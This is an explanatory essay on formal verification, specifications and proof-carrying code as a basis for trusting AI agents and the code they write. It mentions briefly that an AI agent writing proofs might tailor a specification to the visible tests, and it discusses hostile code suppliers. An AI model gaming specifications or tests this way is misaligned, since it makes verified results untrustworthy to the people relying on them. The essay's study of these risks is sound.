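# Formal verification and proof-carrying code as a basis for trustworthy AI agents

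## What it means to prove something about a program

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a stated requirement, in a form that a machine can check. The idea is about as old as the stored-program computer. Alan Turing sketched a method in a talk in Cambridge in June 1949, Robert Floyd rediscovered it and made it precise in 1967, and Tony Hoare turned it into a small logical system in 1969 (Leroy, 2021, *How can we reason about software?*). Researchers have since verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack, but the method is still uncommon in industry, even among engineers working on medical devices and aircraft (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

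Proof-carrying code applies formal verification to programs from untrusted suppliers. The supplier attaches a proof to the program, and the recipient checks the proof instead of trusting the supplier. AI systems now write programs, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or making payments) act through them, so the supplier may well be an AI system. How far proofs can support trust in such a system depends on exactly what they prove.

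Every verification has four parts. The *program* is the text that a computer will execute. The *specification* states in logic what the program must do or must never do. The *proof* is a chain of steps concluding that the program meets the specification. The *checker* is another program that accepts the proof only if it can confirm every step. Anyone who relies on the result has to understand the specification and trust the checker, but doesn't need to read the program or the proof. This makes verification attractive when the code's author is unknown, or is an AI system that produces more code than people can review.

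### Before and after

Take a withdrawal from a bank account. The program is a single instruction, which replaces the balance by the balance minus the amount:

```
{ balance ≥ amount }  balance := balance − amount  { balance ≥ 0 }
```

The condition on the left is the *precondition*, which must hold before the instruction runs, and the condition on the right is the *postcondition*, which must hold afterwards. The general form, {P} C {Q}, means that if P is true when the command C starts, then Q is true when C finishes. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* puts the braces around the program instead, with the same meaning.

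The proof uses Hoare's rule for assignments, which works backwards from the postcondition, balance ≥ 0. Replacing "balance" with the expression that the instruction stores there gives balance − amount ≥ 0, which is the precondition rearranged. The proof doesn't depend on particular sums of money, so it holds for all sums that satisfy the precondition. The precondition fails for a customer who has 20 and asks for 30, so the proof does not cover that case, and the caller must test for it before using the instruction.

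Longer programs are chains of such steps, in which the postcondition of one instruction serves as the precondition of the next. Turing explained the benefit with the addition of five four-digit numbers. Someone who has only the total must check the whole addition at once, because of the carries. If they also have the sum of each column, they can check each sum separately.

### Loops

A loop may run any number of times, so nobody can write out its steps one by one in advance. The way round this is an *invariant*, a statement that stays true each time the loop takes a step. The following program adds the numbers from 1 to n, where n is zero or more:

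```
i := 0;  s := 0;
while i < n do
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i
```

The postcondition is s = n(n+1)/2. The invariant is that s = i(i+1)/2 and i ≤ n. For n = 4 the values are:

| Rounds completed | i | s | i(i+1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

The table only illustrates the invariant. A proof that covers any number of rounds needs three facts. First, i and s are both 0 at the start, so the invariant holds. Second, if the invariant holds before a round, it also holds afterward, because the round adds i + 1 to s, and i(i+1)/2 + (i+1) equals (i+1)(i+2)/2, which is the invariant's formula for the next value of i. The loop runs only while i < n, so i cannot exceed n. Third, when the loop stops, i is no longer below n, so i = n and the invariant becomes the postcondition.

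### Proofs and tests

Running the program with n = 4 and seeing 10 is a test. A faulty program that returned 2ⁿ − 1 would pass the tests for n = 0, 1 and 2 and first fail at n = 3, where it would return 7 instead of 6. A tester can always add cases, but there are too many numbers to try them all. Dijkstra concluded in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of factors, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Current hardware could do it in about seven months at a billion multiplications a second, but a 64-bit multiplier has 2¹²⁸ pairs, which would take some ten trillion years even at a billion billion a second.

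However, the proof that the loop works for every input assumes whole numbers with no upper limit. If the machine stores s in a single byte, whose largest value is 255, the sum no longer fits at n = 23, where it should be 276. Hoare listed three things a machine might do at that point: stop, stay at the largest value, or wrap round to zero and carry on counting, which here would give 20. He advised stating the machine's rule as one of the preconditions. Testing n = 23 on the real machine would have revealed the problem, which a proof for ideal numbers would have missed.

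### Correct if it finishes

Hoare's example was a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with the remainder r equal to x and the quotient q equal to 0, and as long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. His twelve-line proof shows that, for all nonnegative integers x and y, x = r + y × q and r < y when the program ends. If y is 0, the program keeps subtracting 0 from r and never ends. The theorem still holds in that case, because Hoare's notation describes the result only "provided that the program successfully terminates".

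Computer scientists call this weaker claim *partial correctness*. *Total correctness* adds that the program finishes. The difference matters in practice because a payment program that hangs before paying anyone satisfies every partial-correctness statement about it. Floyd analyzed the same division program two years before Hoare, with the precondition that y is greater than zero, and he attached to each point of the flowchart a quantity that must fall as the program runs. Turing had asked for such a quantity in 1949. In the summing loop it is n − i, which for n = 4 takes the values 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. A whole number cannot keep falling forever without going below zero, so the loop ends.

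### Two families of tools

People use tools to do this for all but small programs. With one family of tools, including Dafny, Verus (for the language Rust) and SPARK (for a subset of Ada), programmers write preconditions, postconditions and invariants next to the code. The tool uses these to compute *verification conditions*, logical formulas that, if true, imply that the program meets its specification. For the summing loop, these are essentially the three facts above. The tool then passes the formulas to an *SMT solver*, a program that can automatically determine whether many formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data are true. Floyd foresaw this arrangement in 1967, when he proposed that the programmer annotate only the entrances and one point in each innermost loop and that a theorem prover do the rest.

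An SMT solver looks for values that would make a formula false. If it establishes that there are none, the formula holds. Suppose the programmer forgot the part of the invariant that reads i ≤ n. The solver could then return i = 5, s = 15 and n = 4. These values satisfy the rest of the invariant and the loop has stopped, but s is not 10. The program is correct and never reaches that state, but the verifier still rejects the program because the invariant is too weak to rule the state out. Much of the work with these tools is repairing invariants after such failures, and sometimes the solver stops without an answer.

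The other family consists of *proof assistants*, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. People or AI systems write the proof, usually with commands that each generate many small steps. A small part of the software called the *kernel*, which in some systems has fewer than a thousand lines of code, then accepts or rejects the finished proof. This design goes back to LCF, a prover that Robin Milner and others built in the early 1970s, in which the only way to create a theorem was to apply one of the built-in rules of inference. The rest of the software can be large and complex, and its errors can waste time, but they cannot get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel also has a bug, which has happened.

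Proof assistants can express practically any mathematics, but using them takes more work. Verifiers with an SMT solver require less work, but their users usually have to trust a much larger program. The two approaches can be combined. Isabelle, for example, can call outside solvers and then reconstruct the proofs they find through its own kernel.

### What no tool can do

A solver that sometimes gives up invites the hope for a better one that never does. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that this hope is vain. Rice's theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour, that is, of which outputs it returns for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, then no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always return the right answer, yes or no. (Whether the text of a program contains the word "while" is a different sort of question, and an easy one.)

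An appendix to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which also works with the summing program. Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program M and every input w, whether M stops when run on w. Suppose a procedure D could tell whether any given program correctly sums the numbers from 1 to n. For any M and w, we can write a program T that runs M on w, discards the result, and then computes the sum. T is a correct summing program if M stops, but never reaches the sum if M runs forever. Applying D to T would therefore tell us whether M stops on w. Since this would work for every M and w, it contradicts Turing's result, so D cannot exist.

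The theorem rules out only a procedure that is right about *all* programs, though people often take it as proof that verification is hopeless. A tool can still be right whenever it gives an answer and return "unknown" otherwise. Such tools prove that moderately sized industrial programs, including Windows device drivers, always finish. The author of a program can also supply the proof. The program T was contrived to contain an unsolved question, and nobody has to accept such a program. A cautious recipient can reject any program that comes without a proof, but will lose some good programs that way.

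The same distinction applies to the debate over whether anyone can verify that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply Rice's theorem and conclude that the question is undecidable for an arbitrary model. They add that systems can still be built from operations already proved to be aligned, and recommend that designers guarantee from the start both that a system is aligned and that it always halts. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes this use of Rice's theorem, arguing that in his formalism it cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. The dispute has limited practical importance because developers choose which machines they build, and a result about arbitrary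 machines need not apply to the ones they choose. Even if Fox is right, his result does not supply a definition of "moral" that a checker could use.

### Finding a proof and checking one

Each line of Hoare's twelve-line proof has a note in the margin giving the axiom, the lemma, or the rule and earlier lines from which it follows. Line 5, for instance, follows from lines 4 and 3 by the rule for joining two instructions. A reader can check it by comparing the shape of three formulas with the shape of the rule. This takes no insight, and a short program can do it. Longer proofs take longer to check, but the checking always finishes.

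Finding the proof is harder, because somebody has to come up with the invariant. The postcondition of the summing loop, s = n(n+1)/2, can't serve as the invariant because it is false until the last round. The statement that works mentions i, and none of Hoare's rules produces it. A machine could generate every possible text in order of length and try each as a proof. This search eventually succeeds if a proof exists, though it could take billions of years. Otherwise it never stops, and nobody watching it can tell whether it will succeed.

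This asymmetry makes proofs a natural job for AI systems that are inventive but unreliable. Kleppmann argues that it does not matter if a language model makes up nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. For this reason, he predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering, and that the difficulty would move to writing the right specification. His claim that nonsense does not matter holds only if the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false statement as proved.

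### Three meanings of "a verified AI system"

The phrase can refer to a proof about the trained network, a large mathematical function that turns an input into an output using numbers set by training. A typical claim would be that changing an image by less than a certain amount never changes the label the network gives it. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out deciding such claims, because a single pass through a fixed network always finishes and there are finitely many possible inputs. But there are too many inputs to check one by one, as with Dijkstra's multiplier but on a far larger scale.

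It can also refer to ordinary software, such as the system that isolates the network from the rest of a computer, or code that the network has written. Kleppmann has this case in mind, and the summing loop is a small example of it. A proof that a payment library never overdraws an account is useful no matter who wrote the library, but it does not show whether an agent that uses the library will pay the right person.

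Finally, the proof may concern the actions that an agent is allowed to take. The program is then a gate between the agent and the world, and the specification is a rule, for example that no transfer above a fixed sum goes out without a person's approval. Proving this requires no understanding of the network, and the proof holds whatever the network proposes, provided that every action passes through the gate.

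## Specifications and what a proof promises

*beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two ways for a system to fail. The program can depart from its specification, or the specification can depart from what people need. A proof rules out only the first. For example, if a specification only requires a gate to block any single transfer above a fixed sum, a gate can be proven correct and a thousand transfers just below that sum could still empty the account.

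### What specifications cover

*Functional correctness* means that a program returns the right output for every permitted input. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, describe a function that sorts only the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on. It turns [9, 1, 3, 7, 8, 2, 4] into [4, 1, 3, 7, 8, 2, 9]. Their specification requires that the output contain the same elements as the input, that the elements at positions divisible by three be in order, and that all other elements stay where they were. For any given list, only one output satisfies this specification, whatever algorithm produces it. Yang and colleagues deliberately leave out crashes and memory use, which depend on the programming language.

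*Isolation* means that a program cannot touch what does not belong to it. Its most common form is memory safety, which means that a program never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that verifies software for clients, gives the programming language Rust as an example. Rust's compiler checks memory safety automatically, so a program written in the safe part of Rust will not make memory errors, but it can still make other mistakes, such as paying the wrong person. An operating system kernel can provide isolation on a larger scale by preventing each program from altering another's data, but this does not restrict what a program does with its own data.

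Other specifications concern *side channels*, which leak information through something other than a program's output, such as its running time. Suppose a password check must answer "yes" exactly when the guess equals the password. A program that compares the two letter by letter and stops at the first difference is functionally correct. But it runs slightly longer for each correct letter at the start, so an attacker who can measure the time precisely enough can find the letters one at a time. For a password of eight lowercase letters, this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of up to 209 billion.

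The usual remedy is a *constant-time* specification. If two runs differ only in the secret, the program must execute the same instructions in the same order and access the same memory addresses. Because this compares two runs, watching one run can never reveal a violation. A compiler could also break this property when it translates the program. Software Foundations, an online textbook series, describes a modified version of CompCert, a verified C compiler, that is proved to preserve it. Even then, the processor may take longer to compute with some numbers than with others. Lau (2026) points out in *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* that the traditional contract between hardware and software does not cover timing.

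Leaks can also arise from choices that a specification deliberately leaves open. The part of a system that hands out memory can usually return any free address, so that engineers can later improve how it chooses one. A version that picked an address in the lower half of memory when a secret bit was 0, and in the upper half when it was 1, would meet this specification and reveal the bit to anyone who saw the address. Users expect such choices not to depend on secrets, but ordinary specifications don't require this. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) addresses this problem.

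Whether an omission from a specification matters depends on how the program is used. A password check that stops at the first wrong letter is dangerous on a public server, where attackers may be able to time it to guess the password letter by letter, but harmless if nobody else can time it. *When is a Verified Program Secure?* (2026), from the University of Washington's PLSE research group, argues that it is essentially false to call a verified program secure without knowing where it runs, who uses it and why.

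### A sorting routine that returns nothing

A specification can also miss the very thing it was meant to capture. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, in *IronSpec*, describe a mistake that many newcomers to verification make, which is to specify sorting by a single postcondition:

```
for every i from 0 to length(out) − 2:   out[i] ≤ out[i+1]
```

A specification for a sorting program might require only that each element of the output be no larger than the next. A program containing only `return []` meets this specification, because an empty list has no neighbouring elements to be out of order. A proof that the program meets the specification would be valid, even though the program is useless for sorting.

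The missing clause is that the output contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. The part about the number of times is necessary, as the input [7, 2, 2, 1] shows:

| Output | In order | Same elements | Each the same number of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| [] | yes | no | no |
| [1, 42, 100] | yes | no | no |
| [1, 2, 7] | yes | yes | no |
| [7, 2, 2, 1] | no | yes | yes |
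| [1, 2, 2, 7] | yes | yes | yes |

A specification can also be too strong. If the new clause required the output to equal the input, no program could meet the specification for an unsorted list. The proof would fail, and the developer might spend days looking for a bug in correct code. That is annoying but safe, whereas a specification that is too weak can let the proof succeed for incorrect code.

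The corrected specification still doesn't limit the running time. A program could try every possible order of the list until it found the sorted one. It would meet both clauses and always finish, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 billion billion orders, and at a billion orders a second the search could take 77 years. Swamy and Lahiri (2026), in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, show how to close this gap for insertion sort by bounding the number of comparisons, though not the time in seconds. They add a counter that exists only in the proof, and the postcondition limits it to n(n−1)/2 comparisons for a list of n elements, which is 190 for a list of 20.

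If the program sorts payments by amount, the two clauses allow two payments of 50 to come out in either order. They also don't forbid the program from sending a copy of the list to somebody else. Whether the proof rules that out depends on whether the verification tool tracks network access.

### Specifications that cannot fail

A *tautological* specification is true of every program. Suppose the withdrawal program from the previous section, with its postcondition balance ≥ 0, stores the balance in Lean as a natural number, which cannot be negative. The postcondition is then always true, and the proof succeeds even without the precondition. Lean defines 20 − 30 as 0 for natural numbers, so a customer with 20 in the account can withdraw 30 and be left with a balance of 0.

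A *vacuous* specification holds only because the situation it describes never arises. If a precondition contradicts itself, such as by requiring both balance ≥ amount and balance < amount, the verification tool will accept any program because there is no case to check. In January 2022, Notional Finance found that a verified program it was running on a blockchain let the same money be spent twice. Goldweber and colleagues report that part of the specification was vacuous and that manual reviewers had missed this.

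A simple defence is to check that the specification accepts a program known to be correct and rejects one that is deliberately broken. For almost any function on lists, `return []` is a good broken candidate. IronSpec, a tool by Goldweber and colleagues, extends this idea. Developers write small proofs about particular inputs and outputs to see whether the specification permits what they expect. The tool also alters the specification, but not the code or proof. If the proof still passes with a stricter specification, the code does something that the original doesn't require, and a person has to decide whether that was intended. Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification bugs this way in six real verified systems, with at least one in each.

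Swamy and Lahiri applied a similar test to programs that AI agents had written and verified for the algorithms in a standard textbook. For each algorithm, an agent wrote a small program that calls it on a concrete input, then tried to prove the expected result from the specification. This exposed gaps in the specifications of 8 algorithms. The specification for inserting an entry into a hash table, for instance, allowed the program to report failure every time, even when the table had space.

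A worse case was Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a group of points. For a triangle whose links have weights 1, 2 and 3, the right answer is the first two links, with a total weight of 3. The agent could not prove this, because the specification covered only the shape of the data and a few boundary values. Agents repaired these gaps over several rounds, with criticism from Swamy and Lahiri. The other 44 algorithms passed, but Swamy and Lahiri call it hasty to conclude from such small tests that the specifications for those algorithms are precise.

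Another check is to have two people or AI systems independently write specifications from the same description, then try to prove them equivalent. A failed proof often points to a mistake or an ambiguity in the description. A successful proof is weaker evidence, because both writers may have misunderstood the description in the same way.

It also helps if whoever writes the specification has not seen the code. Someone who starts from the code tends to describe what it does, including its bugs. For example, "the output is in order" accurately describes a sorting function that always returns an empty list. As a related precaution, Swamy and Lahiri suggest having separate agents write the tests and hiding the tests from the agents that write the proofs. Otherwise an agent could write a specification of sorting that covers only lists of three elements because the test uses three. They have not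 seen this happen in practice, and the faults they did see were omissions.

### When the reference is wrong

CLEVER measures how well AI systems write specifications, using 161 small programming problems in Lean. Each problem has an English description and a reference specification written by a person. The AI system writes its own specification from the description and must prove it equivalent to the reference. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, AI systems completed all of these steps for 1 of the 161 problems.

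*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the exercise with three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The agents could also report that a task was impossible, but had to support this with an argument or a counterexample. The audit found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the 161 problems. The CLEVER team reviewed these findings and accepted all of them.

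Of the 80 flawed references, 48 contained mistakes in how the Lean was written. The most common, in 15 problems, was an "and" in place of an "if … then". The sorting condition should read "*if* i is a position in the list other than the last, *then* out[i] ≤ out[i+1]". With "and", it requires every number to be a position in the list, which no program can satisfy because the list is finite. In 21 problems, the reference was based on a misreading of the English description. Proving programs correct did not reliably expose such errors. The three agents proved programs correct against 34, 33 and 24 of the flawed references, more often when the flaw weakened the specification.

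Even a sound reference was an unreliable test of a specification. For the 80 problems with sound references, the agent based on Claude wrote a defensible specification for 78 but could prove only 65 equivalent to the reference. Usually the problem description left something open, such as how to handle inputs outside the normal range, and the agent made a different choice from the one in the reference. Sosso and colleagues also asked Claude for every defensible reading of 105 problems where it had not matched the reference under an improved prompt. It produced 290 specifications, of which 15 matched. The agents themselves judged whether a specification was defensible, and the researchers inspected those judgments only for Claude, so the figure of 78 is less certain than the count of flawed references.

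An equivalence test can also be too permissive. CLEVER's test counts two specifications as equivalent if every program that meets one for all inputs also meets the other, and vice versa. Suppose two specifications are both impossible to meet for the empty list, and for all other lists one requires ascending order and the other descending order. No program meets either, so the test counts them as equivalent. Claude obtained two matches from specifications that no program could meet. Sosso and colleagues propose comparing specifications input by input, or requiring an example program that meets each one.

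Scores under CLEVER's rules therefore reflect agreement with one author's specifications, which were wrong about half the time. When the agents proved programs against their own specifications, Claude succeeded with a defensible specification on 151 of the 157 feasible problems, but only 60 of those would count if the specification also had to match the reference.

Yang and colleagues grade specifications on examples instead of comparing them with a single reference. For each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, which is also the source of CLEVER's problems, they gave six language models the English description and a correct program, and each model wrote a specification for Rocq. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification accepts every correct output in the tests, about 756 per problem on average, and could not prove that it accepts any of ten wrong outputs, which the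 researchers produced by making small changes to the correct program. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 problems (28.05%), and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 2 (1.22%).

These scores, which look much worse than the audit's results, depend on both writing specifications and proving outputs from them. Given specifications written by human experts, the best model completed all the proofs of correct outputs for only 50 of the 164 problems. A low score can therefore come from missing proofs rather than bad specifications, and Yang and colleagues call a failed proof inconclusive. The method can also be too lenient, because it required no proof when a model judged that a specification rejected a wrong output. The models were also older than those in the audit, although seeing a correct program should have made their task easier.

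The audit is probably the better guide to what current systems can do, and it suggests that they can specify a single small function well. It is much less clear how anyone would know that a specification was good without a trustworthy reference, and new software usually has none.

### Is specification the bottleneck?

Kleppmann predicts that the difficulty will move to writing specifications, but critics doubt that this shift would gain much. The programming blog Haskell for all argues that a specification detailed enough for a coding agent must be as precise as code, so writing specifications replaces writing code without reducing the work.

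Galois goes further and doubts that most software has a coherent specification. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and small operating system kernels, the well-known successes of formal verification, do have one, but web browsers don't. Several years of effort failed to produce one even for the PDF document format, which has a carefully maintained standard. Every PDF reader repairs faulty documents in its own way, and Galois could not determine whether most documents in a large collection were good or bad. When it asks clients whether their system should allow some behavior, they have often never considered the question. Galois expects that if proofs became easy to produce, we would quickly get verified compilers and kernels, but progress would then stall.

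Adam Chlipala, an MIT computer scientist who co-wrote the work on constant time, thinks that most engineers are "much too pessimistic" about specifications. In *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, he argues that a specification describes what a program should achieve, but not how. Someone querying a database in SQL describes the records they want, and the software works out how to find them. The sorting example supports him, since the same two clauses cover every sorting algorithm. This rebuts the claim that specifying a program is just programming it again, at least where most of the complexity comes from making the program fast. It does not help with a browser, where much of the complexity lies in what the program should do.

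*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* mainly argues that verifying more of a system leaves fewer specifications that people have to get right. For example, a program might find an item in a list by sorting the list and then using binary search. Binary search is fast but, as the newsletter Computer Things notes, correct only for a sorted list. Suppose the sorting routine's specification requires only that its output be sorted. Both parts pass when checked separately, but if the routine returns an empty list, the search will report every item as missing.

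Now suppose someone tries to prove the whole program correct, with the specification that it answers "yes" exactly when the item is in the original list. The proof fails because the specification of sorting doesn't connect the sorted list to the original one. This exposes the missing clause even if nobody reviewed that specification. Chlipala argues that once a proof covers the whole system, people need to trust only the specifications at the very top and the very bottom. He and his colleagues have built such a proof for a lightbulb controlled over the internet, and that single proof covers the application, the compiler and the processor.

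The evidence from Swamy and Lahiri supports Chlipala's view for internal parts, since the gap in the specification of Prim's algorithm appeared as soon as another program had to rely on it. But no other program relies on the top-level specification. CLEVER's reference specifications were all top-level, and half were wrong. The method also doesn't reveal omissions that the top-level specification shares. For example, the lookup program would pass even with the sorting routine that may take 77 years, because neither specification mentions time. Chlipala concedes that internal specifications may still be flawed in ways the overall theorem doesn't track.

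*Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* argues that almost any proved specification protects against attackers who inject their own code into a program. Suppose a service is proved to return only positive numbers. An attacker who could make it run arbitrary code could make it return zero, so the proof also rules out that attack. CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) had made the same point about a program for finding shortest paths. Even a proof that the program returns only points on the map would fail if an attacker could make it run arbitrary code.

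This is a real benefit, but it concerns outsiders who seize control. It does not stop a leak that gives the attacker no control, and a specification of a verified version of the compression library zlib missed an attack. It is also little help against a hostile supplier, who can write unwanted behavior into the program from the start wherever the specification does not rule it out. Chlipala himself makes exceptions for timing leaks and for AI systems with wide freedom to act, whose possible harm in the physical world is much harder to specify than a sorted list.

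For suppliers, *rewrite all the code all the time* proposes writing each specification as though a bitter competitor were going to implement it. That is good discipline, but it does not show the writer which clause is missing. *how to solve secure program synthesis*, another LessWrong post, considers specifying only the critical parts, such as the handling of credit card data, and leaving the rest to a language model, but points out that anything can turn out to be a security issue, even user interface design.

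Chlipala also expects the world to become easier to specify. He argues that as businesses hand more work to machines, they will have an economic reason to simplify the dealings those machines handle. That may happen in some areas, but PDF is a discouraging precedent. It was a format for machines from the beginning, yet it became harder to specify. Users blame the software when a document won't open, so every maker of PDF readers has a reason to accept faulty files.

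## Writing programs so that they can be verified

Two programs can meet the same specification, yet one can be much harder to prove correct than the other. Each fact that a proof must establish is a *proof obligation*, and much of the skill in writing verifiable programs is in creating few obligations, or only easy ones. Binary search is small enough that we can list all of its obligations.

### The obligations of a binary search

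Binary search looks for a key in a sorted array. It compares the key with the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain the key, and repeats:

```
lo := 0;  hi := length(a) − 1
while lo ≤ hi do
    mid := (lo + hi) / 2                  (rounded down)
    if a[mid] < key then lo := mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key then hi := mid − 1
    else return mid
return −1
```

The precondition and postcondition of a piece of code together form its *contract*. Here the precondition is that the array is in ascending order. The postcondition is that the result is a position of the key, or −1 if the key occurs nowhere. The invariant is that every element before position lo is smaller than the key and every element after position hi is larger, with lo never below 0 and hi never past the end of the array. The quantity that shrinks is hi − lo + 1, the number of positions still to search. For the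 array [2, 5, 8, 12, 16, 23, 38] and the key 20, which is missing, the values are:

| lo | hi | Positions left | mid | a[mid] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 23 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | – | – |

At the start, no elements lie before lo or after hi, so the invariant holds. If a[mid] is smaller than the key, the ascending order guarantees that everything before mid is smaller too, so lo can move to mid + 1. A symmetric argument applies to hi. When lo passes hi, no position remains where the key could be. The proof must also show that mid lies between lo and hi. Otherwise the program could read outside the array, or the number of remaining positions might not decrease.

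The remaining obligation is to prove that lo + hi fits in a machine integer. The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, but if lo = 1,500,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000, the sum is 3,500,000,000. A machine whose arithmetic wraps around stores −794,967,296 instead, and half of that is −397,483,648, which is not a valid array index. The invariant allows these values of lo and hi, so a verifier that models 32-bit arithmetic rejects the program.

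The fix is to compute mid as lo + (hi − lo) / 2. With the same numbers, hi − lo is 500,000,000, half of that is 250,000,000, and mid is 1,750,000,000. This always works because 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi inside the loop, so neither hi − lo nor mid can exceed hi. Unsigned integers go up to 4,294,967,295, so they can hold lo + hi in this example, but they introduce another problem. If the key is smaller than every element, the program eventually sets hi to 0 − 1, which an unsigned integer cannot represent.

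Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reports that he put this bug into Java's standard library himself, where it remained for about nine years until it broke somebody's program. The same bug was in the version in Jon Bentley's *Programming Pearls*, which Bentley had proved correct and then tested. His proof assumed that mid was the true average of two numbers, and arrays large enough to break that assumption, with a billion elements, were inconceivable in the 1980s. Bloch concludes that a proof isn't enough without testing, but testing had also missed the bug for two decades, and a proof about machine integers would have exposed it. In 2008 Bloch had to correct his repair for C because it still added two signed integers, and the C standard leaves the result undefined if such a sum overflows.

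### Design choices that remove obligations

To verify a program that calls the search, one only has to prove that its array is in order, and can then assume the postcondition. Without a contract, the proof would have to cover the loop again at every call. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) use contracts this way throughout their work on SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Once they have proved a function's contract, their tool stores it and applies it wherever the function is called. One small function takes a number below 6,658 and returns its remainder on division by 3,329. Because division is slow, it uses two multiplications, a shift and a subtraction instead. A proof about code that calls this function only needs to establish that the input is below 6,658.

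The search is also a *pure* function, which means its result depends only on its arguments and it has no other effects. If it fetched each element from a shared file, another program could alter the file between two rounds, and the elements before lo might no longer be smaller than the key. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) gives a small example of a function wrongly declared pure. The function is a counter that goes up by one at each call, so two calls with the same argument return different results when the program runs, even though Rocq accepts a proof that the results are equal. Programmers commonly avoid such problems by putting all the decisions into a pure core and leaving a thin outer layer to read files and send messages. Proofs about the core can then ignore the order of outside events, though the outer layer still needs its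 own tests or proofs.

If a search returns −1 for a missing key, every caller must show that the result isn't −1 before using it as a position. Types can remove the need for this proof. If the search instead returns a value of a type with two forms, "found at position i" and "absent", the compiler can reject any program that uses the position without handling the absent case. Similarly, if only the sorting routine can create values of the type "sorted array", the search's precondition holds automatically. The trading firm Jane Street finds that such guarantees greatly help AI agents write code. Types can also eliminate whole classes of error, such as data races, in which one thread changes data while another is using it.

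Memory ownership addresses a problem that most larger programs have but the binary search doesn't. Suppose a program sorts array a, writes to array b, and then searches a. In C, a and b may overlap in memory, so the proof has to show that writing to b left a sorted. With ten arrays, there are 45 pairs that might overlap. Rust's compiler ensures that, at any moment, a piece of memory has either a single reference that can change it or any number of references that can only read it. A program that passes this check needs no separate proof that its arrays don't overlap, so the proof can treat each array as a plain value. As *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) explains, a function that changes its argument in place becomes one that takes the old value and returns the new one. This is valid because nothing else can read or change the value while the function is using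 it.

The proof of the search still mixes arguments about sorted order with arguments about 32-bit integers. *Refinement* separates them into layers. A refinement proof shows that a detailed program does only what a simpler description allows. For the search, the top layer could be the statement "return any position of the key, or report that it is absent". The middle layer would be the loop above with unlimited whole numbers, and the bottom layer would be the same loop with 32-bit integers. Only the proof linking the top and middle layers depends on sorted order, and only the proof linking the middle and bottom layers has to deal with overflow. The faulty midpoint breaks only the second proof, so a programmer can fix it without changing the first. A lower layer can also settle choices that a higher one leaves open. For the array [5, 5, 5] and the key 5, the top layer allows positions 0,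 1 and 2, and the loop returns 1. The operating system kernel seL4 is the best-known large program with a proof in such layers.

Ho and colleagues needed a refinement of this kind for the hash function SHA-3, which condenses an input into a short fingerprint. The official standard describes how to hash a complete input, but SymCrypt accepts input and returns output in pieces. They added a proof-only record of all the bytes so far and used it to relate each SymCrypt call to the standard.

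### Unverified search, verified checker

Sometimes it is easier not to prove the complicated program at all. It proposes an answer together with evidence, and a small proved program checks the evidence. For the search, a position p is enough:

```
"found at p":     0 ≤ p < length(a)   and   a[p] = key
"absent, at p":   0 ≤ p ≤ length(a)   and   a[p−1] < key < a[p]
```

In the second line, p is the position where the key would belong, and the checker skips any comparison that would read outside the array. For the key 20, the evidence is position 5. The checker confirms that a[4] = 16 is less than 20 and a[5] = 23 is greater, which proves that 20 is absent because the array is sorted. Bloch's Java code already supplies this evidence, because for a missing key it returns −(lo + 1), here −6, from which the caller can recover 5.

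The checker has no loop, so its proof needs no invariant and no shrinking quantity. It also never computes a midpoint, so it avoids the search's overflow bug. The search may still crash or return a wrong answer, but the checker will not accept one. However, nobody has proved that the search ever finds an answer, so the program must handle rejections. The array must also be sorted, and checking that takes a pass through all of it.

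A processor computes with values held in a few fast storage places called registers, and a compiler must decide which values share one. A good assignment is hard to find, but checking one only requires confirming that no two values needed at the same time share a register. CompCert, the verified C compiler, uses an unverified program to find the assignment. Monniaux and Boulmé call such programs oracles. CompCert does not assume that their answers are right, and may check them before using them.

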